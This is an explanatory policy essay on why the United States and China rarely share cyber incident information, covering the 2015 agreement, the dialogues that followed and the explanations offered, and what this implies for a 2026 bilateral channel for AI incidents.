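# Why cyber incident information rarely passes between the United States and China, and whether AI incident information would

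## What cyber incident information is and how it normally travels

A cyber incident is an event that compromises a computer system or its data, whether by attack or by accident. The affected organisation learns things that others could use, such as that a system is down, which flaw let the intruder in, and what signs of intrusion other organisations should look for on their own machines. Companies share such information every day, and so do governments that trust each other. The governments of the United States and China share very little of it with each other, although they promised in 2015 to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity.

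In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua of what the two presidents had settled in Washington. An AI incident is an event in which the malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour of an artificial intelligence system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Whether the two governments will notify each other of AI incidents depends on why they have mostly not done so for cyber break-ins. That depends in turn on the kind of information involved, because "incident information" covers several different things, and a government may be willing to share one but not another.

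### Five kinds of information from one intrusion

A hypothetical company sells software that hospitals in Ohio and Guangdong use to order and track blood supplies. Intruders enter its network through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by another firm. They copy records for three weeks and then scramble the company's servers, so hospitals in both countries go back to ordering blood by telephone.

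The simplest piece of information is that an incident has happened. The supplier knows first, its customers notice within hours, and its insurer and regulator hear soon after. Hospitals gain most from a prompt notice, because they can switch to paper before stocks run low, and a health ministry gains from knowing that shortages in ten cities have a single cause. This information has little technical value to an attacker, but releasing it can hurt the supplier. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the US standards agency's handbook, lists financial loss, legal action and loss of reputation among the possible results of disclosing sensitive information. An announcement also alerts any intruders still inside a network that they have been noticed.

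The investigators whom the supplier hires will then find indicators, the technical traces of an intrusion. Examples in the handbook include the address of a server from which an attacker controls compromised machines, the fingerprint (or "hash") of a malicious file, and the subject line of a malicious email. The supplier and its investigators hold the indicators from this case. A security vendor whose software runs on thousands of other networks may have collected the same ones elsewhere, and an intelligence service may have them from watching the attackers' own servers. Other potential targets can use these indicators to protect themselves. A hospital, for example, can load the file's fingerprint into its security software the same afternoon it receives it. But once attackers see that defenders know an address, they rent another, a reaction that Johnson and colleagues call "threat shifting".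 Sharing an indicator that only someone inside the attackers' network could have seen also reveals that someone was inside.

The flaw in the remote-access equipment is a vulnerability. The intruders and the investigators know about it, and the maker knows once the investigators have reported it. The flaw is a zero-day if the maker does not yet know about it or has not yet fixed it. Once a fix is available, every user of the equipment benefits from hearing about the vulnerability. Before then, a full description helps attackers at least as much as defenders, because attackers can use it to break into the systems of the maker's other customers. The finder therefore usually informs the maker privately and withholds the details until the fix is ready. The law may also dictate whom the maker has to inform, as it does in China.

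The attackers' methods are harder to write down. For example, these intruders might have stolen an administrator's password on the first day, deleted the backups before scrambling anything, and worked only at weekends. Specialists call such methods tactics, techniques and procedures, a range that runs from the broad aim to the exact steps. A single victim sees only one instance, so the parties who can recognise a pattern are those with many cases on file, chiefly large security vendors and intelligence services. Defenders can use this knowledge for longer than an indicator, because a group can replace a server in minutes but needs much longer to change its habits. Johnson and colleagues say one benefit of sharing is that attackers bear the expense of developing new methods. They also warn that security logs and scan results can expose what a defender is able to detect. A detailed account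 of the attackers' methods would show a government that employs them what to correct.

Another kind of incident information is attribution, the judgment of who carried out or ordered the intrusion. Technical traces rarely settle it. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes attackers who plant foreign-language markers or reuse another group's code so that someone else is blamed. Governments therefore often rely on secret sources, and the judgment is usually made by intelligence services and a few vendors. Ministers need it to choose a response, and prosecutors need it to bring a case. The engineers restoring the blood-ordering system hardly need it, since they would close the same hole and reset the same passwords whoever the intruder was. Publishing an attribution has two drawbacks. It is an accusation, and the accused party will want to know how the accuser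 found out.

So most of the information that helps a distant hospital soonest carries fairly little risk to reveal, while riskier details do it little immediate good. The vulnerability is an exception, because other users of the equipment need to know about it urgently, but it does great harm in the wrong hands.

### How the information moves among allies and companies

In most countries the supplier can call a computer emergency response team (CERT), which receives incident reports and coordinates repairs. China's national team is CNCERT/CC. In the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this work. Engineers on teams in different countries deal with one another directly, and their cooperation depends heavily on whether they have met. Tonga's delegate described a real case similar to the invented one at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session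 of the new Global Mechanism* in July 2026. After an attack on Tonga's health system in 2025, the country's existing relationships with partners brought rapid assistance, without waiting for the joint public attribution that Tonga eventually made with Australia and New Zealand.

Companies also share within their own industry, through bodies called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) in the United States. Finance and health care each have one. They organise by industry because, according to Packt's practitioner manual *Threat intelligence sharing*, attackers use the same methods on one member after another, so members who pool what they know become harder to attack. In the invented case, the health-care centre would circulate the file's fingerprint to hospitals that have never dealt with the supplier. Some members contribute only if their names stay off the report. Johnson and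 colleagues argue that anonymity lowers the risk to a firm's reputation and so brings in more information, but that recipients trust a report from an unknown source less and cannot tell whether two such reports come from two victims or one.

A firm may be franker with its industry group than with a regulator, because a firm that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. It finds that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs.

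Security vendors are a third source of incident information. They see attacks on their customers' machines, and many publish reports that describe indicators and methods and sometimes name a suspected group. Vendors publish partly to advertise, but the reports are still useful. Because they are public, a hospital technician in Guangzhou can read an American vendor's report the day it appears, without anyone having to agree to share it. People who say that China and the United States do not share threat intelligence (information about attackers, their tools and their methods that helps others detect or stop them) mean intelligence that has not been published.

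For unpublished material, the sender usually attaches a label that limits how far the recipient may pass it on. The most common scheme is the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts a message to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them share it with colleagues, and with clients who need the information to protect themselves. Green allows sharing with the wider professional community, and clear sets no limit. The labels have no legal force of their own. Recipients respect them because anyone who forwards a red message to the wrong person will probably not get another. That threat is much stronger within a circle of people who expect to need one another again than outside it.

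Allied governments also share what their intelligence services know, generally after removing details that would reveal the source. But a classified warning is of little use to a company whose staff lack security clearances. Johnson and colleagues note that clearances are slow and expensive to get and that foreign employees cannot hold them.

Police forces, unlike the response teams, want evidence. If the server that controlled the intrusion is in a data centre in the Netherlands, an American investigator can informally ask a Dutch colleague to make sure the hosting company keeps its logs. If prosecutors want to use those logs in court, one justice ministry normally has to send another a formal request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and the process can take months. The hospitals have recovered by then, so the police route seldom helps anyone defend a network during an attack.

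### Notification, request and exchange between the United States and China

Governments can do three quite different things with a channel, and discussions of "information sharing" often run them together.

A notification is a message from one government telling another that an incident has happened. The sender has no duty to say more, and the other government need not reply. For example, Washington might tell Beijing that a supplier to hospitals in both countries is out of action and that the cause is not yet clear.

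In a request for help, one government asks another to take an action, such as shutting down a server in Guangdong, preserving its logs, or saying who rented it. The requesting government has to reveal at least one indicator, the server's address, and usually some of its suspicions. It can then judge how well the other government responded. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) lists reviewing the "timeliness and quality of responses" to such requests as an aim of the talks.

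In an exchange of threat intelligence, two sides continually share indicators, methods and possibly vulnerabilities, without waiting for a particular incident. This requires the most trust, because each side has to believe that the other is sending material of similar value and will not pass what it receives to its own attackers.

The distinction also matters for AI. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a channel for factual, technical notices, without attribution or intelligence exchange. They prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands.

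Several routes between the two countries already exist on paper, and they are not interchangeable.

| Route | Purpose | What it is suited to carry |
|---|---|---|
| National response teams (CNCERT/CC and CISA) | Technical coordination to contain an attack or repair a system | Notifications, requests and, if both teams are willing, indicators |
| Police contacts, including a cybercrime hotline from 2016 | Quick help with a criminal investigation | Requests |
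| Mutual legal assistance agreement, signed in 2000 | Evidence in a form that a court will accept | Formal requests |
| Beijing–Washington hotline | Direct contact between the leaderships in a crisis | Notifications and assurances |
| Defense Telephone Link | Contact between the two defence establishments | Notifications and assurances |
| UN directory of contact points | Finding the right official in another government during an incident | Notifications and requests |

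The two hotlines are for political and military crises, and the people at either end are not engineers. Elmgren and Koh point out that the Defense Telephone Link also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is a long time when malicious software is spreading. The cybercrime hotline was closer to the technical work. The Diplomat (2016) reported in June that the two sides had agreed on its scope and procedures and planned to test it before September.

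The UN directory is the newest route in the table. It opened in May 2024, and by mid-2025 about 120 states had nominated contacts, most of them naming both a diplomat and a technician. According to the PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, Russia had proposed that the diplomat handle political questions and the technician pass on data about threats and incidents. Pleil sets out the agreed procedure. An official calls or emails the listed contact in the other country, describes the incident in as much detail as possible, asks for further information and says how urgent the matter is. The contact answers at once or estimates when an answer will come, and the two then agree on a channel for the rest of the conversation. The directory does not store the sensitive messages, and the exchange stays confidential unless both sides consent to pass it on.

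The directory is a list of contacts with some conventions for using it, and several governments wanted to keep it that way. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history of the UN negotiations, records concerns about adding a platform for real-time information sharing, and objections from some states to using the directory for political assessments of other states' conduct. The European Union sees the directory as most useful where two governments have no existing bilateral or regional contacts, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

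No route in the table is mainly meant for a standing exchange of threat intelligence. The response teams could run one if their governments let them, but it would need people who meet regularly and know what the other side has done with earlier material. The two governments once came close to arranging such meetings. China Daily's *Cyber dialogue playing 'important role'* (2016) reports that in December 2016 they suggested regular working-level meetings on network protection and planned another round of their cybercrime dialogue for 2017.

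## What the 2015 agreement promised and how its meetings stopped

The meetings that officials planned in December 2016 were part of the two governments' second attempt at regular cyber talks. The first had lasted less than a year.

### The working group of 2013

A Cyber Working Group of American and Chinese officials first met in July 2013. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013) describes it as the main platform for talks on cyber issues and says the group would meet again before the end of that year. The officials decided to strengthen coordination between the two national response teams, CNCERT/CC and US-CERT (the American team at the time), and a separate item provides for direct consultations between them. The plan therefore included contact between engineers, the route best suited to a technical warning, from the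 beginning.

On 19 May 2014 the U.S. Justice Department announced the indictment of five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It accused them of hacking six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for Congress, quotes the attorney general's remark that no state actor had faced charges for this type of hacking before.

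China suspended the working group the same day. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014) attributes the suspension to America's "lack of sincerity" about solving cyber problems through dialogue. It also calls the charges fabricated and describes China as a victim of American hacking and surveillance. American officials tried to revive the group on a visit to Beijing that July but failed, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014).

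Adam Segal, a cyber policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this was typical. In *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022), he argues that Washington wanted the talks more than Beijing did, and that Beijing often treated them as something to offer or withdraw depending on the state of the relationship. He also recounts that in 2014 the Pentagon tried to lead by example by briefing Chinese officers on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations. It hoped to convince them that it was exercising restraint, but the PLA gave no briefing in return.

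### The threat of sanctions

The United States then turned to economic pressure. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone it found responsible for serious malicious cyber activity, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. By the end of August the administration was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals, according to *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* (Hackett, 2015). President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September for his first state visit.

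Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate. He met the secretary of state, the secretary of homeland security and the national security adviser. According to anonymous officials cited by Fortune (2015), the talks produced a decision to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit but no real common ground on sanctions. China also reportedly arrested several hackers at American urging before the summit. But Segal writes in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* that China did not publicise the arrests and the US government had not confirmed them. Foreign security experts suggested that the suspects had supplied malicious software to the PLA but did not belong to it.

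The threat of sanctions concerned commercial cyber espionage, which is state-backed hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of companies. In these accounts, no one threatened sanctions over unanswered requests for information such as server logs. The promises to share information seem to have been a secondary part of a bargain that was mainly about theft and a trouble-free summit.

### What the two presidents agreed

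The two governments published the agreement on 25 and 26 September 2015 as parallel lists of outcomes rather than a treaty. The cyber passages in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) match almost word for word in English, so the two sides at least started from the same wording.

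Under the first commitment, a government that asks the other for information or help over malicious cyber activity should get a "timely" response. Neither list defines "timely", and a prompt refusal would arguably satisfy the wording. Both governments also agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity from their territory, as far as their own laws and international obligations allow. In the invented case of the blood-supply software, an American investigator who traced the intruders to a server in Guangdong could have asked for its logs. China would have owed a response, but could have cited Chinese law to refuse the request.

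Even that would have been an improvement. In *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, an analysis from the EastWest Institute, a think tank, McConnell writes that neither government had had much success getting help from the other before 2015. McConnell also sees the commitment as a first step towards compliance with the rest of the agreement. If a government denies carrying out an attack, the victim can ask it to help stop the attack and see whether it does.

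Each side also agrees to keep the other informed about the status and results of these investigations "as appropriate", so either government could withhold an update it considered inappropriate without breaking the agreement.

The best-known commitment is that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets or other intellectual property by computer to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. An accuser would have to show that a government knew about a theft and that its purpose was commercial. Both are hard to establish from outside. Analysts disagreed about how much China had conceded. McConnell thinks the commitment restates what both governments already said, since neither had ever admitted to such theft. Rollins and colleagues think China appeared to accept for the first time the American distinction between spying for national security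 and spying for business. These readings are compatible, because China could accept the distinction in words while still denying that it had ever spied for business. Segal later wrote that Chinese officials never seem to have embraced the distinction.

On norms, the two governments "welcome" a July 2015 report by a United Nations group of government experts and agree to create a senior experts group to discuss the subject further. McConnell explains that in diplomatic usage "welcome" is warmer than "note" but much weaker than "endorse". The UN report, which was non-binding, contained norms that Washington had promoted, including a duty to assist other states and a ban on attacking their computer emergency response teams in peacetime. It also included a sentence, reflecting Chinese and Russian concerns, that accusations against states should be substantiated.

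The remaining commitments set up a "high-level joint dialogue" on cybercrime, which would meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would chair it for the United States, and an official of ministerial rank would lead for China. It would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests. McConnell calls the promise of a first meeting in 2015 the most measurable commitment in the agreement.

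The last item in the text was a hotline for "the escalation of issues that may arise" in responding to requests. The two American chairs, Lynch and Johnson, likewise describe it in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* as a line for urgent issues or difficulties that officials had failed to resolve by other means. An investigator still waiting for those server logs could ask a superior to call Beijing about them. Nothing in the wording provides for using the hotline to warn the other country that an incident is under way.

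### What the text leaves out

In the agreement, neither government promised to stop spying for intelligence, as emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red CyberPhone*, a blog post written on the day of the announcement, points out. Both could therefore keep breaking into each other's systems while answering each other's requests about break-ins. Intruders had recently stolen data on 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees. American officials suspected China, but the director of national intelligence said that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same, given the chance.

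The agreement also creates no duty to share threat intelligence, or even to send a notification. Apart from updates on investigations, a government has to provide information only when the other asks, and a government can ask only about something it has already noticed. If American analysts had learned that a criminal group was inside a Guangzhou hospital's network, the United States could have kept quiet without breaking any of the commitments. The agreement also excludes accidents, since it covers only "malicious" activity. If a faulty update had stopped the blood-ordering software in both countries, neither government would have been entitled to an answer.

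The agreement has no provision for verification. In the dialogue, officials would review responses to requests, which both sides could check against their own files, but no one would inspect anything to see whether commercial theft had stopped. McConnell expected people to watch whether attacks from Chinese territory declined. If they did not, he wrote, the United States would need evidence of the Chinese government's involvement before it could claim a violation. Xi had already raised this difficulty. At their joint press conference, Obama relayed Xi's remark that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and said that he understood (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

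The text also sets no penalty for breaking the agreement. If China broke it, the American remedy was the threat of sanctions, which had also produced the agreement. Obama told reporters that the sanctions order remained available and that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" Xi preferred that the United States raise its concerns with China through existing channels, and asked that neither side politicise the issue.

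The agreement names four Chinese bodies for the dialogue: the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the internet regulator. It does not name the PLA, whose officers the 2014 indictment had charged, and Rollins and colleagues mention observers who worried that the agreement might not reflect the PLA's intentions. The dialogue did include the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and the US intelligence agencies, so officials on each side had to consider that the other side's spies might read their requests.

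### The four meetings

The first dialogue was held in Washington on 1 December 2015. Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side, so the American departments were dealing mainly with China's police ministry. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the ministers agreed on guidelines on what information a request should contain and how promptly the other side should reply. They also planned a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident to learn who on the other side has authority to do what. Network protection specialists from both countries were due to meet two days after the dialogue.

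The second dialogue took place in Beijing in June 2016. Guo chaired it again, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) lists only "representatives" of the two American departments as his counterparts. Officials had held the tabletop exercise in April and found it useful enough to plan another. They also planned a network-protection seminar for August, a workshop on handling formal requests under the mutual legal assistance agreement, and an action plan against criminals who use fake business emails to obtain payments. According to an account on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn (2016), the American officials called for more information sharing and more cooperation on specific cases.

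The third meeting, in Washington in December 2016, produced the most detailed plans. The U.S. Department of Justice lists regular working-level meetings, a proposal to write standard procedures for cooperation on network protection, feedback from each side on whether the other's information had been useful, and a round table with technology companies early in 2017. Both sides also said they intended to give timely help with incidents affecting critical infrastructure, which comes closer to the problem of the hospitals than anything in the 2015 text.

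In April 2017 the new American president, Donald Trump, and Xi reorganised the talks into four broad dialogues. Cybercrime went into the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met on 4 October 2017. USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* calls it a continuation and expansion of the 2015 mechanism. Cyber was now one of four subjects, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) lists it third, after the return of people under deportation orders and the control of narcotics, and before fugitives. The summary sets deadlines for the deportations, including travel documents within 30 days, but none relating to cyber incidents.

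The official summaries of these four meetings describe the hotline, the exchange of technical data and the plans for another meeting as follows.

| Meeting | Hotline | Malware samples and other technical data | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Officials will work out its scope, goals and procedures | Both sides will "enhance exchanges on network protection" | June 2016 |
| June 2016 | Both sides settle the procedures and plan a test before September | Both sides decide to share threat information regularly, including more malware samples | Second half of 2016 |
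| December 2016 | Both sides welcome its launch and will "continue to use" it | Both sides "propose" regular sharing of malware samples and malicious internet addresses | 2017, and yearly from then on |
| October 2017 | Both sides intend to "make full use" of it | Both sides will go on "maintaining and enhancing" information sharing | Possibly 2018 |

### What the two sides exchanged

Based on the summaries, officials almost certainly met, agreed on guidelines, and held the April exercise and the August seminar, but it is much less clear how much usable information they exchanged.

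In June 2016 the two sides decided to share threat information regularly, "including increasing" the sharing of malware samples, which are copies of malicious programs that analysts can study to extract indicators. The word "increasing" suggests that they had already shared a few samples. The December 2016 summary contains only a proposal for regular sharing, and the procedures for it were still unwritten. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* also described the December outcome as an agreement to begin sharing indicators, so regular sharing had probably not started by the end of 2016. The October 2017 summary refers to "maintaining" information sharing, as if it had started by then, but mentions no sample, address or warning that either side had received.

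Guo gave a more positive account. CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016) reports that he claimed "tangible results" in fighting cybercrime and exchanging information. He may have been thinking of criminal cases, where there was more activity. But basic communications had progressed slowly. According to Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* (2016), which cites the Wall Street Journal, temporary email addresses counted as a key achievement in June 2016, nine months after the summit, and officials were still working on permanent ones.

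Any real exchange of information most likely took place in criminal cases. At the first dialogue the two sides reviewed progress on cases identified during the September talks, and Chen (2015), in *Consensus reached on cybercrime*, reported for China Daily that they had chosen a number of cases for cooperation. By December 2016 they had a "Status Report on U.S./China Cybercrime Cases" for judging how well the cooperation worked, which suggests that there were cases to report on. But the summaries name no suspect, victim or investigation and do not say how many requests either side sent or answered, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two governments kept their first promise of 2015, to answer requests in a timely way.

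The summaries do list kinds of crime, including child pornography, online fraud, firearms sales, terrorist use of the internet and, from December 2016, drugs sold on hidden online markets. Theft of trade secrets appears in 2015, and in June 2016 both sides committed to prioritizing commercial theft of intellectual property. In December they chose to focus on hacking and online fraud, and separately repeated the pledge against commercial theft. Most of these are crimes by private individuals that both governments want to stop. Police can cooperate on a child pornography case without revealing anything about their own government's hacking, but they can rarely do so when the suspect may work for a ministry.

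### Whether anyone used the hotline

The hotline took about a year to set up. McConnell had expected the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Justice to answer it, and Chen reported that it would connect officials up to ministerial rank. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, the Ministry of Public Security announced in August 2016 that its line to the Department of Homeland Security was working, but CyberScoop dates the launch to the December meeting. Most likely, the line was working by August and the ministers formally launched it in December.

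There is little evidence that anyone used the hotline. In December 2016 the two sides decided to "continue to use" it, which implies earlier use, but the test planned for that summer would be enough to explain the phrase. They also promised to review its use routinely, but the October 2017 summary includes no results from such a review. Neither the official summaries nor Segal's accounts describe a call about an actual incident, so it is unknown whether the hotline ever carried one.

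In 2015 the hotline was a way to complain about requests that had produced no result. In October 2017 the two governments described it more broadly, as a means of addressing urgent issues arising from "significant cybersecurity incidents", with contact between leaders or working officials as needed. This is close to the kind of incident channel they agreed to create for AI almost nine years later. But the broader description came just as the meetings that were supposed to supervise the hotline were coming to an end.

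### How the meetings stopped

The October 2017 summary anticipated another dialogue in 2018 if the two sides made progress on all four subjects. Further cyber talks therefore depended partly on how fast China took back people whom the United States wanted to deport. Segal's 2022 survey of the bilateral talks mentions no second round. The senior experts group on norms met only once, in May 2016, under the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

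Scholars and officials from both countries did meet in November 2017, at one of a long series of semi-official talks. Segal, who took part, writes in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (2017) that the American side gave what he understood as a mild warning about "backsliding" on commercial espionage. The Americans wanted Beijing to respect the spirit of the 2015 agreement as well as the letter. He heard no Chinese response. The Chinese participants were also unwilling to discuss military cyber operations. Segal attributed this to lasting anger over the indictment of the five PLA officers, which had ended the first working group three and a half years earlier.

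Relations then worsened over tariffs, investment and technology exports. Segal suggests Chinese policymakers may have concluded they had little to gain from continuing to honour the agreement.

The commitments may still formally stand. In October 2017 the two governments restated the 2015 consensus in five points and declared that all the documents from the three earlier dialogues "remain valid". They dropped the twice-yearly schedule and the senior experts group, but kept the promises to respond in a timely way and to refrain from commercial theft. Segal's 2022 testimony describes the agreement as a brief success that had ended, but records no formal withdrawal by either side. The 2015 text has no end date and no procedure for leaving, so it could fall out of use without either government renouncing it. In 2022 Segal also recommended that the two governments exchange more information during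 cyber incidents and identify points of contact for a crisis. They had already agreed to both in writing by 2017.

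## Three explanations of why so little is shared

Despite all these arrangements, there is little sign that the two governments exchanged much outside ordinary criminal cases. Many American security specialists attribute this to rivalry because, they say, each government spies on the other, and a victim that tells a spy what it has found helps the spy. The Chinese government blames American conduct, above all hacking and public accusations. Other scholars, from both countries, think the channels were badly designed. These explanations could each be partly right, but they lead to different expectations about AI incidents.

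### Rivalry

The case for rivalry is an argument about incentives. Those who hold it rarely spell it out, but it has roughly four premises:

1. Each government regards the other as a leading suspect in serious intrusions into its networks.
2. The information that would most improve each side's defences is therefore information about the other side's operations.
3. Intruders who learn what a victim has found can change their servers, tools and methods before the victim benefits.
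4. Neither government can inform the other's defenders and be confident that the other's spies will not see the message.

If the premises hold, a government that shares its most valuable information makes its own networks easier to break into. Staying silent would then be rational even if relations were fairly good and both leaders wanted to cooperate.

There is little doubt that the two countries are suspicious of each other. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a group of American and Chinese scholars, write in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* that each country sees the other's cyber operations as one of the most serious threats to its national security. The Cipher Brief calls the result a classic "security dilemma", in which the steps each side takes to protect itself leave both worse off.

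Suppose American analysts suspect that China's Ministry of State Security is behind the intrusion into the invented blood-supply company, and know the address of a server the intruders use. If they sent the address to CNCERT/CC for the hospitals in Guangdong and the ministry saw it, the intruders would move to another server. The analysts would then lose sight of the operation with almost no benefit to the hospitals.

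American officials worried about this kind of loss well before 2015. Segal writes that the United States at first hesitated to confront China over commercial theft, partly because it wanted Chinese help with the world economy and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, and partly because it feared that a public accusation would reveal its technical measures. Sending the same details privately to the suspected government would reveal those measures to the party that could use them most.

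The worry also affects companies. Lawfare's *The Dark Side of International Cybersecurity Information Sharing* warns that some foreign partners are poor choices for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. It gives the example of Symantec, an American security company that ended an alliance with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Symantec feared that the alliance would stop it from getting classified threat information from the US government, even if nothing leaked. Huawei denied any affiliation with the Chinese government.

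Some Chinese officers seem to reason in a similar way. After the Pentagon briefed the PLA in 2014, the PLA gave no briefing in return. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyber Transparency for Thee, But Not For Me* suggests that PLA leaders thought the Americans had told them only what anyone could find on the internet, so they had little reason to reveal more themselves. It adds that PLA leaders' view of the balance of power in cyberspace inclined them against sharing information with potential adversaries.

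But this argument applies only if the recipient is the intruder or is on the intruder's side. If a criminal gang scrambled the blood-supply company's servers for ransom, a warning to Beijing would not tip off the culprit, and Chinese police might arrest someone. If a faulty update caused the failure, there is no culprit to tip off. If hackers from a third country were responsible, China might be another of their targets. Levite and colleagues recommend that the two countries begin with ransomware because it is a serious problem for both but not a major source of friction between them.

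The exception is narrower in practice than on paper. In the first days of an incident, when a warning is most useful, the victim often does not know whether the cause is a gang, a government or a faulty software update. Governments also work with criminals. Segal notes that in 2021 the White House accused Beijing of using criminal groups as proxies. A government that shares selectively may also reveal information by what it leaves out. If Washington told Beijing about every criminal intrusion and no others, Beijing could infer which operations Washington had noticed and whom it suspected.

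For AI, the rivalry explanation implies that whether one government notifies the other will depend on who or what caused the incident. Suppose the blood-ordering software relied on an AI model, and an update made the model misjudge how much blood hospitals in both countries needed. Either government could warn the other without helping an enemy. The same would be true if a terrorist group used a model to plan an attack. But if someone copied a leading American model from its developer's computers, the US government would probably suspect China and keep quiet about what it had found.

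The two governments already suspect each other over AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials see America as the main source of threats to AI safety. It cites a 13 September essay in which Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

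An honest account of why an advanced AI model malfunctioned would also reveal to a competitor something about how the model works and where it is weak, a problem that is less acute for ordinary computer failures. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, values AI talks with China partly for this kind of insight. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her argument that by staying away the United States would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read her remarks would have a reason to put as little as possible in a notice. American officials are similarly suspicious and allege that China sends spies to unofficial AI talks, according to *Deep mutual distrust*.

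On this view, an AI channel might carry short notices about accidents, criminals and terrorists, but it would carry very little about stolen models, military systems or the technical cause of a failure.

### American conduct, as Beijing sees it

The Chinese government's explanation begins with American hacking. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described American surveillance on a very large scale, including PRISM, a programme for collecting data from American internet companies. When the Cyber Working Group first met the following month to discuss Chinese hacking, Chinese officials could cite these documents as evidence of American hacking.

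Chinese commentators still bring up PRISM. In August 2025 a group of countries led by the United States accused three Chinese companies of involvement in hacking. Global Times (2025), a Chinese state-run newspaper, replied that PRISM had proved the United States to be the world's largest "hacking empire", and that some allies who joined the accusation had been victims of American eavesdropping. A Chinese speech published by Geopolitechs also cites Chinese reports that hackers linked to the US government have long targeted critical infrastructure, including in China.

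Americans usually reply by distinguishing spying for national security from spying for business. Beijing has a fairly strong answer. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, points out in Levite and colleagues' volume that the United States has never admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, a destructive cyber operation widely attributed to it and Israel. Lu says Beijing would like a broader agreement by both countries to refrain from cyber operations against each other. Washington regards such operations as a sovereign right, and Beijing concludes that Washington wants to restrict Chinese operations while keeping its own freedom of action. Lu concedes that no country has ever acknowledged its intelligence services' part in a cyber attack, which presumably applies to China too.

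Beijing's second complaint is about evidence. Fan Yang, a law scholar at Xiamen University who contributed to the same volume, objects to "ill-substantiated public attribution", in which a government publicly blames another state without adequate evidence or legal reasoning. China and Russia, among others, have held since 2015 that states must substantiate their accusations. The United States and Britain hold that international law does not require an accuser to disclose its evidence. Fan argues that governments with strong technical capabilities make most of the accusations and benefit from the lack of rules, while a state that is always accused grows increasingly resentful.

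Lu adds that the two sides are not equally able to check a claim. The United States can draw on internet companies, domain-name organisations and financial agencies in its own territory, and China cannot readily get the same records. A case that convinces American analysts may therefore look incomplete to Chinese ones. The World Economic Forum's *Getting to Yes with China in cyberspace* (2017), which summarises an earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reports that Chinese participants believed they would be unlikely to catch the United States cheating. This made them wary of any agreement that would leave them at a disadvantage.

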